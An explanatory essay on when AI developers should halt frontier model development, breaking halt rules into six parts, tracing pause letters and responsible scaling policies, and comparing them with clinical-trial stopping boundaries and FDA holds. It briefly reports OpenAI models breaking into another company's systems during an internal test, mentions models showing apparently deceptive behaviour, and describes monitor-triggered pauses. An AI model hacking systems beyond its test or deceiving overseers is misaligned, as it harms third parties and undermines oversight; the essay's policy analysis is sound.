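# When an AI developer should be obliged to halt development, and who decides

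## The parts of a halt rule

A halt rule, fixed in advance, requires an AI developer to stop some or all of its work on a model once a stated condition holds. The work might be training the model, using it inside the company or offering it to the public, and the stop can be temporary or permanent. Halt rules mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules address the worry that a model may become able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, before its developer has adequate safeguards (misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft). Several companies have written halt rules for themselves, and European Union law contains one.

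### Where a halt can fall

A developer can halt work on a frontier model at any of several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the collection and cleaning of data as the first. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can halt at this stage by delaying the run or stopping it partway. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

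Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge. In the reinforcement learning (RL) training that follows, developers reward the model for good results on tasks and penalise it for bad ones. A halt at this stage leaves the base model as it is and stops it from gaining new skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of the gain in capability.

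Developers alternate this training with testing. A test may also need to be halted, because it can do damage itself. In 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins before any public release. Halting it means cutting off the company's own staff, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened because they know little about models in internal use. At release, the developer gives customers access through a website or a programming interface, or publishes the model as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers that make it up. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by switching off access, but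 nobody can recall open weights, so the last useful moment to halt an open-weight model is just before release.

AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A rule that requires a halt before deployment protects less than it appears to if an agent can already reach the internet during testing.

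### Six parts and an invented example

A complete halt rule has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a scope, a decider, a restart condition and a sanction. For example, an invented company, Tarn, might want a rule to prevent its models from helping amateurs make weapons. The figures in Tarn's trigger come from an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the early thinking on such rules. The other details are invented.

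- Trigger: a Tarn model could give a malicious person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging biological weapon.
- Standard of evidence: thirty volunteers without laboratory training attempt equivalent steps on a harmless microbe, with the model's help. The panel treats the trigger as met unless the results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of 10 percent or more.
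- Scope: Tarn stops the release, internal deployment and further training of that model, and starts no larger one. Work on safeguards continues, and older models stay available.
- Decider: five scientists from outside the company read the results and rule within seven days.
- Restart condition: an outside team spends four weeks trying to draw weapons advice out of the model and fails, and a security audit finds that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the weights.
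- Sanction: if Tarn carries on regardless, a regulator fines it a tenth of its yearly revenue and orders it to withdraw the model.

Suppose two of the thirty volunteers succeed. That is under 7 percent, below the 10 percent trigger, but the panel declares a halt because the test has not ruled out a true rate of 10 percent. At that rate, a group of thirty would produce two or fewer successes about 41 percent of the time. Tarn could have continued only if no volunteers had succeeded, which would happen about 4 percent of the time at a true rate of 10 percent.

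Tarn now trains the model to refuse weapons questions and installs a filter. The outside team gets past both in its second week. Tarn tries again. This time the team spends its four weeks and gets nothing, the audit finds no serious weakness, and work resumes.

At that point the model may contain as much information about weapons as it did before, but the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, has fallen. Two other measures of risk matter for setting a trigger. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose.

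The choice between absolute and marginal risk can reverse the outcome. If a rival's public model already gives amateurs a 12 percent chance of success and Tarn's would give them 13, a trigger of 10 percent absolute risk stops Tarn, but a trigger set on marginal risk might let it proceed because it adds only one point. If several developers in turn proceed on that basis, the chance keeps rising and nobody halts. A developer that may proceed on marginal grounds also has a reason to argue that the increase is small even when it isn't, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its framework for catastrophic risks).

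### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without its trigger, Tarn's rule is a promise to stop when things get too dangerous, with "too dangerous" left undefined. Amodei (2026) makes this kind of promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well be sincere, but no outsider can tell which observation would change his mind.

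Leaving out the standard of evidence does less obvious damage, because the rule still looks complete. Tarn's version puts the burden of proof on the company. If Tarn instead had to halt only when the test showed with 95 percent confidence that the rate was above 10 percent, it would take seven successes out of thirty to stop work. The two versions have the same trigger, but they lead to opposite decisions for any result from one to six successes. A company with no written standard can choose between them after it has seen the result.

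There is a good case for the stricter version. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. It concludes that such decisions need large safety margins. Loose wording also causes trouble. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as a model showing "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them. Whether that is right depends heavily on what "looks like" means, which a standard of evidence has to specify.

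If the rule doesn't specify which activities must stop, Tarn can announce a halt and hold back the public release, but go on training the model and using it in-house. Or it can stop pretraining and use the chips for RL training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that, at the time of Anthropic's November delay, the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. The commenter offered no evidence, but an announcement that covers only pretraining wouldn't show whether the commenter was right. The scope can also be too wide, because a halt that stopped work on safeguards would block the research Tarn needs to restart.

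A rule that doesn't name who decides leaves the decision by default with the company, which bears the cost of a halt. Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, one of its reasons was that it had an incentive not to declare that a capability threshold had been reached, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. This admission is better evidence of the problem than an outsider's suspicion would be, because it goes against Anthropic's own interest.

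The restart condition is easy to forget because people focus on when to stop. Without one, a halt ends when money or patience runs out, or it never ends. An end date is a poor substitute because it can arrive before the problem is fixed.

The last part of a halt rule is the sanction. Without one, Tarn can ignore the panel and suffer only some embarrassment, or avoid even that by amending the rule first. Anthropic's rewrite removed its commitment to pause, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Williams and Freund regret the loss because breaking the commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, but they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

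### Halts by rule, by choice and by order

Many halts are not required by any rule. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic later disclosed a pause of several weeks after incidents involving its own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the breach forced the company to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both pauses were discretionary, because each company's leaders chose whether to stop, how much to stop and when to resume. Anthropic's November delay was also discretionary, and according to Amodei no incident prompted it.

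OpenAI also adopted something closer to a halt rule. Its new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and if staff cannot resolve the alert in that window, an automatic pause follows. The trigger is an unresolved alert, and software makes the initial decision to pause. Nolan's account mentions no restart condition or sanction.

A government can also order a halt, whether or not the developer agrees. Bengio and colleagues argue that governments must be ready to halt development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. A legally binding order can carry its own sanction but may still lack other parts, such as published evidence or a statement of what the company must show to resume. The categories can overlap, since a legislature can write a trigger into law and leave a regulator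 to enforce it.

Rules let employees, rivals and customers anticipate a halt and check whether it happened. The argument for keeping some discretion is that nobody can write a trigger for a danger nobody has thought of, and Karnofsky concedes that such dangers may turn out to be the important ones. But a halt rule does not stop a company from halting for other reasons, so it can have both a rule and discretion.

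### Where the idea came from

The best-known early call for a halt did not depend on a trigger. On 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US-based think tank, asked all AI companies to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

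Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, and said that systems already on the market could stay there. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments worked out rules for doing them safely. It also acknowledged that the governance measures the letter called for would take longer than the six-month pause. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence replaced the time limit with conditions, calling for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, though it is not obvious how anyone would measure either.

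"If-then" commitments instead make the halt conditional. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and credits the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, with first suggesting such policies. A week later METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR argued that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could accept the same promise. If the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they did not.

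METR listed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These largely overlap with the six parts above, though METR put the decider under accountability and named no penalty. In its bioweapons example, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights would have to stop developing further models with the same bioweapons ability. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

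Karnofsky later gave the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if necessary. Under this scheme, a developer has to halt only if its safeguards aren't ready in time.

| Part | Future of Life Institute letter | METR | Karnofsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | None; the pause starts at once | A dangerous capability that current protections cannot handle | A "tripwire" capability without the matching safeguards |
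| Standard of evidence | None | Tests that give early warning | Tests, with a buffer so that safeguards come early |
| Scope | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | Deployment, further development, or both | Deployment, storage of the model and, if needed, development |
| Decider | The companies; failing them, governments | The developer, open to outside critique | The developer at first; auditors and regulators later |
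| Restart condition | At least six months pass | Protections improve enough | The safeguards are in place |
| Sanction | A government moratorium | None | None until regulation backs the commitment |

Both if-then proposals also included an exception in case less careful rivals continued development. Under METR's proposal, a developer using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky later led the 2026 rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. According to Williams and Freund, the company's main justification was that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind those that did not.

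## How clinical trials fix stopping limits in advance

Tarn's panel ran one test and read one result. In a drug trial, patients join over months or years and results arrive a few at a time. Waiting for the last of them could mean giving hundreds of people a harmful drug, so a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts, looks at the results several times while the trial is running. Each extra look raises the chance that the committee will be misled by a random result. To control that risk, the trial's designers set statistical limits, called stopping boundaries, before it begins. A result beyond these limits is grounds for stopping.

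### Why repeated looks mislead

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the new drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). Even if the drug does nothing, one group will do somewhat better than the other. Statisticians divide the gap between the groups by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would produce, and call the result a z-score. If the drug does nothing, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Researchers who check the results only once usually treat a z-score outside that range as a real effect, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive if the drug does nothing.

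If researchers look at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first z-score beyond 1.96, the risk of a false positive rises to 14.2 percent. The risk is 8.3 percent for two looks and 19.3 percent for ten, according to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides. It approaches certainty as the number of looks grows.

Repeated looks at a trial's data raise the risk of a false result less than the same number of independent tests would, because each look includes all the earlier patients and so the results tend to agree. A developer that may repeat a safety test from scratch, with fresh testers, until its model passes runs the higher risk. If a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent.

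Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that has no effect. With 143 patients in each group, 45 patients in one group had successful outcomes, compared with 29 in the other. The p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, was 0.042. This is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so stopping then would have led to a false finding of an effect. By the end of the trial, the groups were much larger but the gap was still 16 patients, and the p-value had risen to 0.212.

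### Spending an error budget

The remedy is to treat the 5 percent as a budget for the whole trial and divide it among the looks. Let Z₁ to Z₅ be the z-scores at five looks and c₁ to c₅ the limits. If the drug has no effect, the limits must satisfy:

P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁ or |Z₂| ≥ c₂ or … or |Z₅| ≥ c₅) = 0.05

One crude solution is to allow a 1 percent chance of a false positive at each of the five looks, which means a limit of 2.58 every time. This is safe, because the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the five separate chances. But the limit is stricter than necessary, because a fluke at one look often persists at the next, so the false positives overlap and the overall chance is below 5 percent. Statisticians can calculate the overlap from the correlation between the z-scores at each pair of looks, which is the square root of the ratio of the smaller amount of data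 to the larger. Looks at 20 and 80 percent of the data, for example, have a correlation of √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. With those correlations, the constant limit that gives an overall chance of exactly 5 percent is 2.41.

Stuart Pocock proposed that constant limit in 1977. Many other sets of limits also add up to 5 percent, and they differ in how much of that 5 percent they use at early looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a set in 1979 that starts very high and then falls. The Haybittle-Peto rule, which is older and simpler, uses a high limit at every look but the last.

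| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

A trial in France and the United States tested whether the drug AZT was better than a placebo at preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of a planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had the virus. The z-score was 4.03, far beyond all three limits for a look at 60 percent of the data.

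The Haybittle-Peto limits push the total risk of a false positive slightly above the intended level, though it cannot exceed about 6.1 percent, the sum of the risks at each look. Some versions tighten the last limit to compensate. The limits also allow an odd result. A z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look would not stop the trial, but if the evidence then weakened and the z-score fell to 2.0 at the final look, the researchers would declare success. O'Brien and Fleming's limits fall as steeply as they can without allowing this. Multiplying each limit by the square root of the share of data collected always gives 2.04, so in effect the drug needs the same accumulated lead over the placebo to succeed at any look.

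Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but the trial has to be able to run for longer. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* compares designs with five looks at the data and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A trial using Pocock's limits may need up to 21 percent more data than a trial with a single look, and one using O'Brien and Fleming's may need up to 3 percent more. If the drug works as well as the designers hoped, both usually finish sooner. On average, the Pocock design then uses 68 percent of the single-look amount, and the O'Brien-Fleming design uses 75 percent. Most trials use limits close to O'Brien and Fleming's, partly because early data are unreliable, and Pocock himself advised against using his limits.

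All three methods assume that the designers know how many looks there will be, and the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming limits also assume equal spacing. Actual committee schedules don't fit these assumptions. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 patients, the committee had planned seven looks on calendar dates, regardless of how many deaths occurred between them. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82 against a limit of 2.23, and the committee ended the trial after long discussion. Critics asked what would have happened to the error rate if the committee had called an extra meeting. In response, DeMets and Lan developed alpha spending ("alpha" is the statisticians' name for the error budget), which they describe in *Interim Analysis* (1994).

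Under alpha spending, the designers fix a formula for how much of the budget the committee may have used by the time a given share of the data, t, has come in. For a 2.5 percent budget reserved for showing benefit, the version that imitates O'Brien-Fleming is:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a z-score falls below x if the drug does nothing. The University of Washington slides give the example of a trial that will end after 200 deaths. If the committee first looks after 58 deaths, t is 0.29, the formula releases about 0.003 percent, and the limit is 4.00. If it next looks after 110 deaths, the formula has released 0.25 percent in total and the limit drops to 2.81. At the end, the formula has released the full 2.5 percent and the limit is 1.97. If the committee had first met after 80 deaths instead of 58, the limit at that meeting would have been different, but the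 total would still be 2.5 percent.

A committee could abuse this flexibility by scheduling extra looks whenever the results came close to the limit. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying as hard as possible to exploit it could double the error rate. With the commonly used formulas, however, even deliberately timed looks raised the rate no more than could easily happen by accident.

### Harm and futility

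Statisticians often recommend looser stopping limits for harm than for benefit, meaning that weaker evidence is enough to cross them. If a trial wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may prescribe it to thousands of people. Wrongly concluding that an unproven drug does harm means losing a treatment that might have helped, but it leaves the patients in the trial no worse off. Investigators also don't need firm proof of harm to abandon a drug that has yet to show any benefit. A common choice is to allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding benefit.

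Many trials have used equal limits for benefit and harm, and relied on the monitoring committee to act sooner if it was worried. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, call the limit for harm a guide, because clinical judgement matters so much when results suggest harm. If doctors already prescribe the drug widely, there is also a reason to want strong evidence of harm before stopping, because a trial that stops on weak evidence may not persuade them to give it up.

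A committee can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. To estimate that chance, the committee's statistician combines the results so far with an assumption about the patients still to come, often that the drug will work as well for them as first hoped. Many committees consider stopping if the chance falls below 10 or 20 percent. Stopping for futility cannot produce a false claim of benefit, but it can cause a trial to miss a real benefit. Ciolino and colleagues give the example of SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke. Its investigators planned for 1,400 patients and stopped after 1,151, when 20.5 percent of the intensive group and 21.6 percent of the standard group had done well.

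### Two trials that stopped for harm

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were treating such patients with encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, and many believed this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief for both drugs and a third, moricizine. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients. They gave each patient the drugs in turn until one suppressed at least 80 percent of the extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo.

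Doctors were so sure the drugs could only help that the investigators proposed to test for benefit alone, at the 5 percent level. The committee cut this to 2.5 percent and added an advisory limit for harm, also at 2.5 percent. In September 1988 it saw the first results, with the groups labelled X and Y so that members would not know which was which. There had been 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The z-score was −3.43, beyond the −3.22 that the limit would have been at that point. The committee decided that 22 events were too few and let the trial continue.

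The committee's decision to continue the trial may not have been the mistake it appears to be. DeMets and Friedman note that clinics were slow to report deaths, and that a full count would have shown 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the limit. Had the committee stopped the trial, its evidence for stopping would have weakened as the late reports arrived.

By April 1989 there were 48 events, about 16 percent of the number the investigators now expected by the end, and 35 of them were in the group taking the drugs. The z-score was −3.22, beyond the limit of −2.97. Even if the drugs did cut sudden deaths by a quarter, the trial now had only about a 10 percent chance of showing it. The committee recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on those two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a risk 2.5 times as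 high on the drugs. More patients died on the drugs even though the drugs suppressed irregular beats as intended. The beats were a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome that mattered.

Few patients had taken moricizine, and the results slightly favoured it, so the committee let that part of the trial continue as CAST-II. This time it set the significance level for stopping at 5 percent for harm and 2.5 percent for benefit. The investigators also added a placebo group to the initial two-week period when patients first tried the drug. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks, and CAST-II ended too.

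The Women's Health Initiative had a harder decision because its treatment had several effects. Earlier observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause cut the risk of coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent. From 1993 the investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. A separate trial gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The plans for both trials named preventing heart disease as the main benefit to monitor and breast cancer as the main harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a later follow-up of the same women.

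By May 2001 the committee was convinced that neither trial would show a benefit for the heart. It let both continue, partly because doctors would not change an established practice without unequivocal results. On 31 May 2002 the breast cancer result in the combined-hormone trial crossed its limit. A summary index covering heart disease, several cancers, stroke, blood clots in the lung, hip fractures and other deaths also pointed to more harm than benefit. The investigators stopped that trial about three years early, when the size of the harm was still quite uncertain. *State of the evidence 2017*, a review of environmental causes of breast cancer, gives the increase in the breast cancer rate as 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 59 percent.

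The oestrogen-only trial ran until February 2004, when the investigators stopped it because of an increased risk of stroke. Women taking oestrogen had a lower rate of breast cancer than those taking the placebo. If a single order had halted both trials in 2002, doctors might have kept assuming that oestrogen alone carried the same cancer risk.

### Why early stopping exaggerates

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to make the drug look better than it is. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a study of such trials, explains that stopping rules are prone to end a trial at a "random high", when chance has inflated the drug's apparent effect. In the study's results, published in 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the trials that stopped early overstated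 the relative benefit by about 30 percent. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, the protocol for a follow-up study, gives the same figure.

Statisticians replied that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because trials that run to the end are also a biased sample. Suppose a drug works and a trial has an 85 percent chance of detecting the effect. The committee checks the data once, halfway through, and stops the trial if the test statistic passes an O'Brien-Fleming limit of 2.80. About a quarter of such trials would stop there, and on average they would overstate the effect by 60 percent. The rest would understate it by 10 percent, because the trials with the strongest early results have already stopped. Comparing the two groups combines both errors, but the errors cancel exactly if researchers pool all the trials and weight them by size.

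Even with the reply, an individual early result is still too high on average, but reviewers shouldn't exclude such trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends that researchers explain their interim looks and stopping guidelines so that readers can allow for this bias. The same bias affects estimates of harm, so a result that crosses a limit early is good evidence that something is wrong but a poor measure of how bad it is. This matters when someone has to decide what would justify a restart.

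### The 3+3 rule

CAST and the Women's Health Initiative each had thousands of patients and a placebo group. The first trials of a new cancer drug often have a few dozen patients and no comparison group, and their stopping rules are much cruder. These trials are meant to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The most common method for doing this in cancer research is the 3+3 rule, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces the rule to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972.

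1. Three patients take the starting dose, and doctors watch for side effects serious enough to rule the dose out.
2. If none of the three has such a side effect, the next three patients take the next higher dose.
3. If two or three of them do, the trial stops, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.
4. If exactly one does, three more patients take the same dose. If all three are free of serious side effects, the trial moves up a dose. Otherwise it stops.

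If a dose is toxic to 30 percent of patients, the chance that none of the first three has a toxic reaction is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.441, and the trial then moves to a higher dose only if none of the next three has a reaction, which also has a chance of 0.343. The total chance of moving to a higher dose is therefore 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49 percent, even though the current dose is already in the range designers usually aim for, which is toxic to between 20 and 33 percent of patients.

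The rule does better at the extremes. The chance of moving to a higher dose is 91 percent if the current dose is toxic to 10 percent of patients, 17 percent if it is toxic to half, and 3 percent if it is toxic to 70 percent. But three patients are too few to estimate the true rate of serious side effects precisely. Even if none of them has one, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on that rate is 63 percent.

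Doctors can accept such a weak test partly because mistakes are small and show up quickly. Each dose exposes three to six patients, the side effects that count appear in the first cycle of treatment, and the next dose is tested too. If one dose were toxic to 30 percent of patients and the next to half, the chance of both passing would be only about 8 percent. Later, larger trials then check the result.

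### What an AI developer lacks

Stopping limits like CAST's need a defined outcome, a comparison group and many independent patients. DeMets and Lan insist that a trial's designers state the main question clearly in advance and make the trial large enough to answer it, because no statistical limit can make up for failing to do either.

An AI developer can define an outcome for a narrow test, as Tarn did when it measured whether volunteers could complete steps on a harmless microbe. That outcome is a surrogate for a biological attack, as suppressing irregular heartbeats was for survival, and nobody can check it by counting attacks. A developer can also create a comparison group for such a test by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine. It has no comparison group for the model's effects after release, because nobody can observe the same world without the model.

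A clinical trial's many independent patients are the hardest part to replace in AI development. Volunteers who test a model are independent of one another, but they all use the same model. A developer can learn a lot by running that model ten thousand times, but every copy shares the same flaws, so a dangerous flaw could appear in all of them at once. A trial committee can also combine January's patients with June's because the drug stays the same, but a model in training changes between interim analyses, and a developer that pools the results may average out the change it was watching for.

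## Who can stop a drug or device trial, and how it restarts

When a result crosses a stopping limit, someone still has to decide whether to stop the trial. In CAST, the monitoring committee could only recommend dropping two of the drugs. Acting on that advice was up to the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for a trial), which in this case was a US government health institute. Investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each hospital), ethics boards and regulators can also intervene, and they see different evidence.

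| Body | What it usually sees | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | Patients at one hospital, often without knowing who is taking the drug | Stop taking part |
| Sponsor | Reports of serious side effects from every hospital, but no comparison of the groups | End the whole trial |
| Data monitoring committee | All the results so far, compared by group | Advise the sponsor to stop |
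| Ethics board | The trial plan, consent forms and safety updates | Suspend its approval |
| Regulator | Whatever the sponsor must submit, and more on request | Order a stop in its own country |

An investigator can stop without anyone's permission. Under the good clinical practice guideline from ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry bodies, an investigator who pulls out without the sponsor's agreement need only promptly give the sponsor, the ethics board and the regulators a detailed explanation. The guideline recommends that an ethics board have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main interest is not medical science. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. Patients can also leave at any time without penalty, an option that people exposed to an AI model's risks mostly lack.

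### Why only the committee sees the comparison

Someone has to know which participants took the drug to judge whether it is causing harm. Suppose 30 people have heart attacks during a trial of an arthritis drug. The sponsor hears about all of them, but some older people would have had heart attacks anyway. An even split between drug and placebo would be little cause for alarm, but if 25 of the 30 were taking the drug, it is probably dangerous.

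The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants a trial's data monitoring committee, not its sponsor, to see interim results comparing the treatment groups. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives bias as the main reason. A sponsor that knew its drug was behind might change which outcomes it counted or which patients it recruited. If the sponsor hasn't seen the results, it can also change the trial in response to outside news without being suspected of trying to rescue a bad result.

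In practice, a statistician outside the sponsor prepares the tables. The data monitoring committee (DMC) first meets in an open session, where the sponsor can discuss recruitment and missing data, and then in a closed session with only the statistician. The FDA treats a comparison between the groups as unblinded even if they are labeled only A and B, so the data still isn't safe to share. Afterwards, the committee may send the sponsor a single sentence: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed."

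A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave went wrong when this secrecy broke down. At the first interim look, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had a heart attack or stroke or died from cardiovascular disease. The manufacturer, Orexigen, published that result in March 2015 while the trial was still running. In 2016, after the trial had ended early, Steven Nissen and colleagues reported the next set of data. Between the two looks, the drug group had 55 new events and the placebo group 43, so the early advantage had not lasted. The trial never established whether the drug was safe for the heart.

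### Why the committee only advises

Under both the FDA draft and the ICH guideline, the sponsor makes the final decision to stop a trial. The sponsor has the legal duties and may know things the committee doesn't, such as the results of its other trials. In December 2004 the leaders of ADAPT, a US trial of two painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, suspended treatment days after their committee recommended continuing. They had just learned that one of the drugs raised the risk of heart problems in a different trial.

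Overruling a committee that wants to stop a trial is harder to defend, because patients could be hurt and the sponsor has money at stake. It is also difficult to do quietly. The FDA recommends that sponsors report every safety-related recommendation to it, and sponsors or investigators must tell ethics boards about significant new information. The regulator can then impose the stop that the sponsor refused. Committee members can also complain to the government. In March 2021 the committee for the US trial of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine told government health officials that the company might have used outdated data in announcing 79 percent efficacy. Within days the company published an updated figure of 76 percent.

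All of this depends on the trial having a committee. US rules require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

The committees are also not fully independent. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally picks the members, who are paid for serving. Under the FDA's draft, members should have no other current financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, no other role in the trial and no strongly held view about the treatment. The draft also warns against applying these limits too strictly, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make treatments for it. ICH asks for "managed conflicts of interest", which is a looser standard. Cytel, a company that provides statistical services for trials, says that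 before the FDA's 2006 guidance it was not uncommon for sponsors to try to put their own employees on committees.

The VIGOR trial, which compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, shows why these ties matter. According to the US broadcaster NPR, the committee learned in November 1999 that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 of a similar number on naproxen (a z-score of about 3.5). The committee voted to continue. Its chairman and his wife owned more than $70,000 of Merck stock, and he agreed to a consulting contract with the company before the trial ended. The vote may still have been honest, since the trial had no placebo group and some researchers thought naproxen might be protecting the heart. But nobody can now rule out that the chairman's financial ties influenced it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its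 heart risks.

Sponsors can also stop trials that should have continued. CONVINCE tested a form of the blood-pressure drug verapamil in 16,602 people, and its sponsor, Pharmacia, closed it two years early for commercial reasons. Too few patients had suffered heart attacks or strokes by then to show whether the drug was as good as older treatments. In an editorial, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called the decision "a broken pact with researchers and patients". Sponsors may therefore halt trials for reasons other than safety, and those reasons matter as much as the halt itself.

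### The FDA's clinical hold

A US drug trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. It objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already running. The rule is section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations, available through eCFR, the government's online edition. The FDA can impose a hold on a first-stage trial if:

- patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
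- the investigators lack the training or experience to run it;
- the document that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks.

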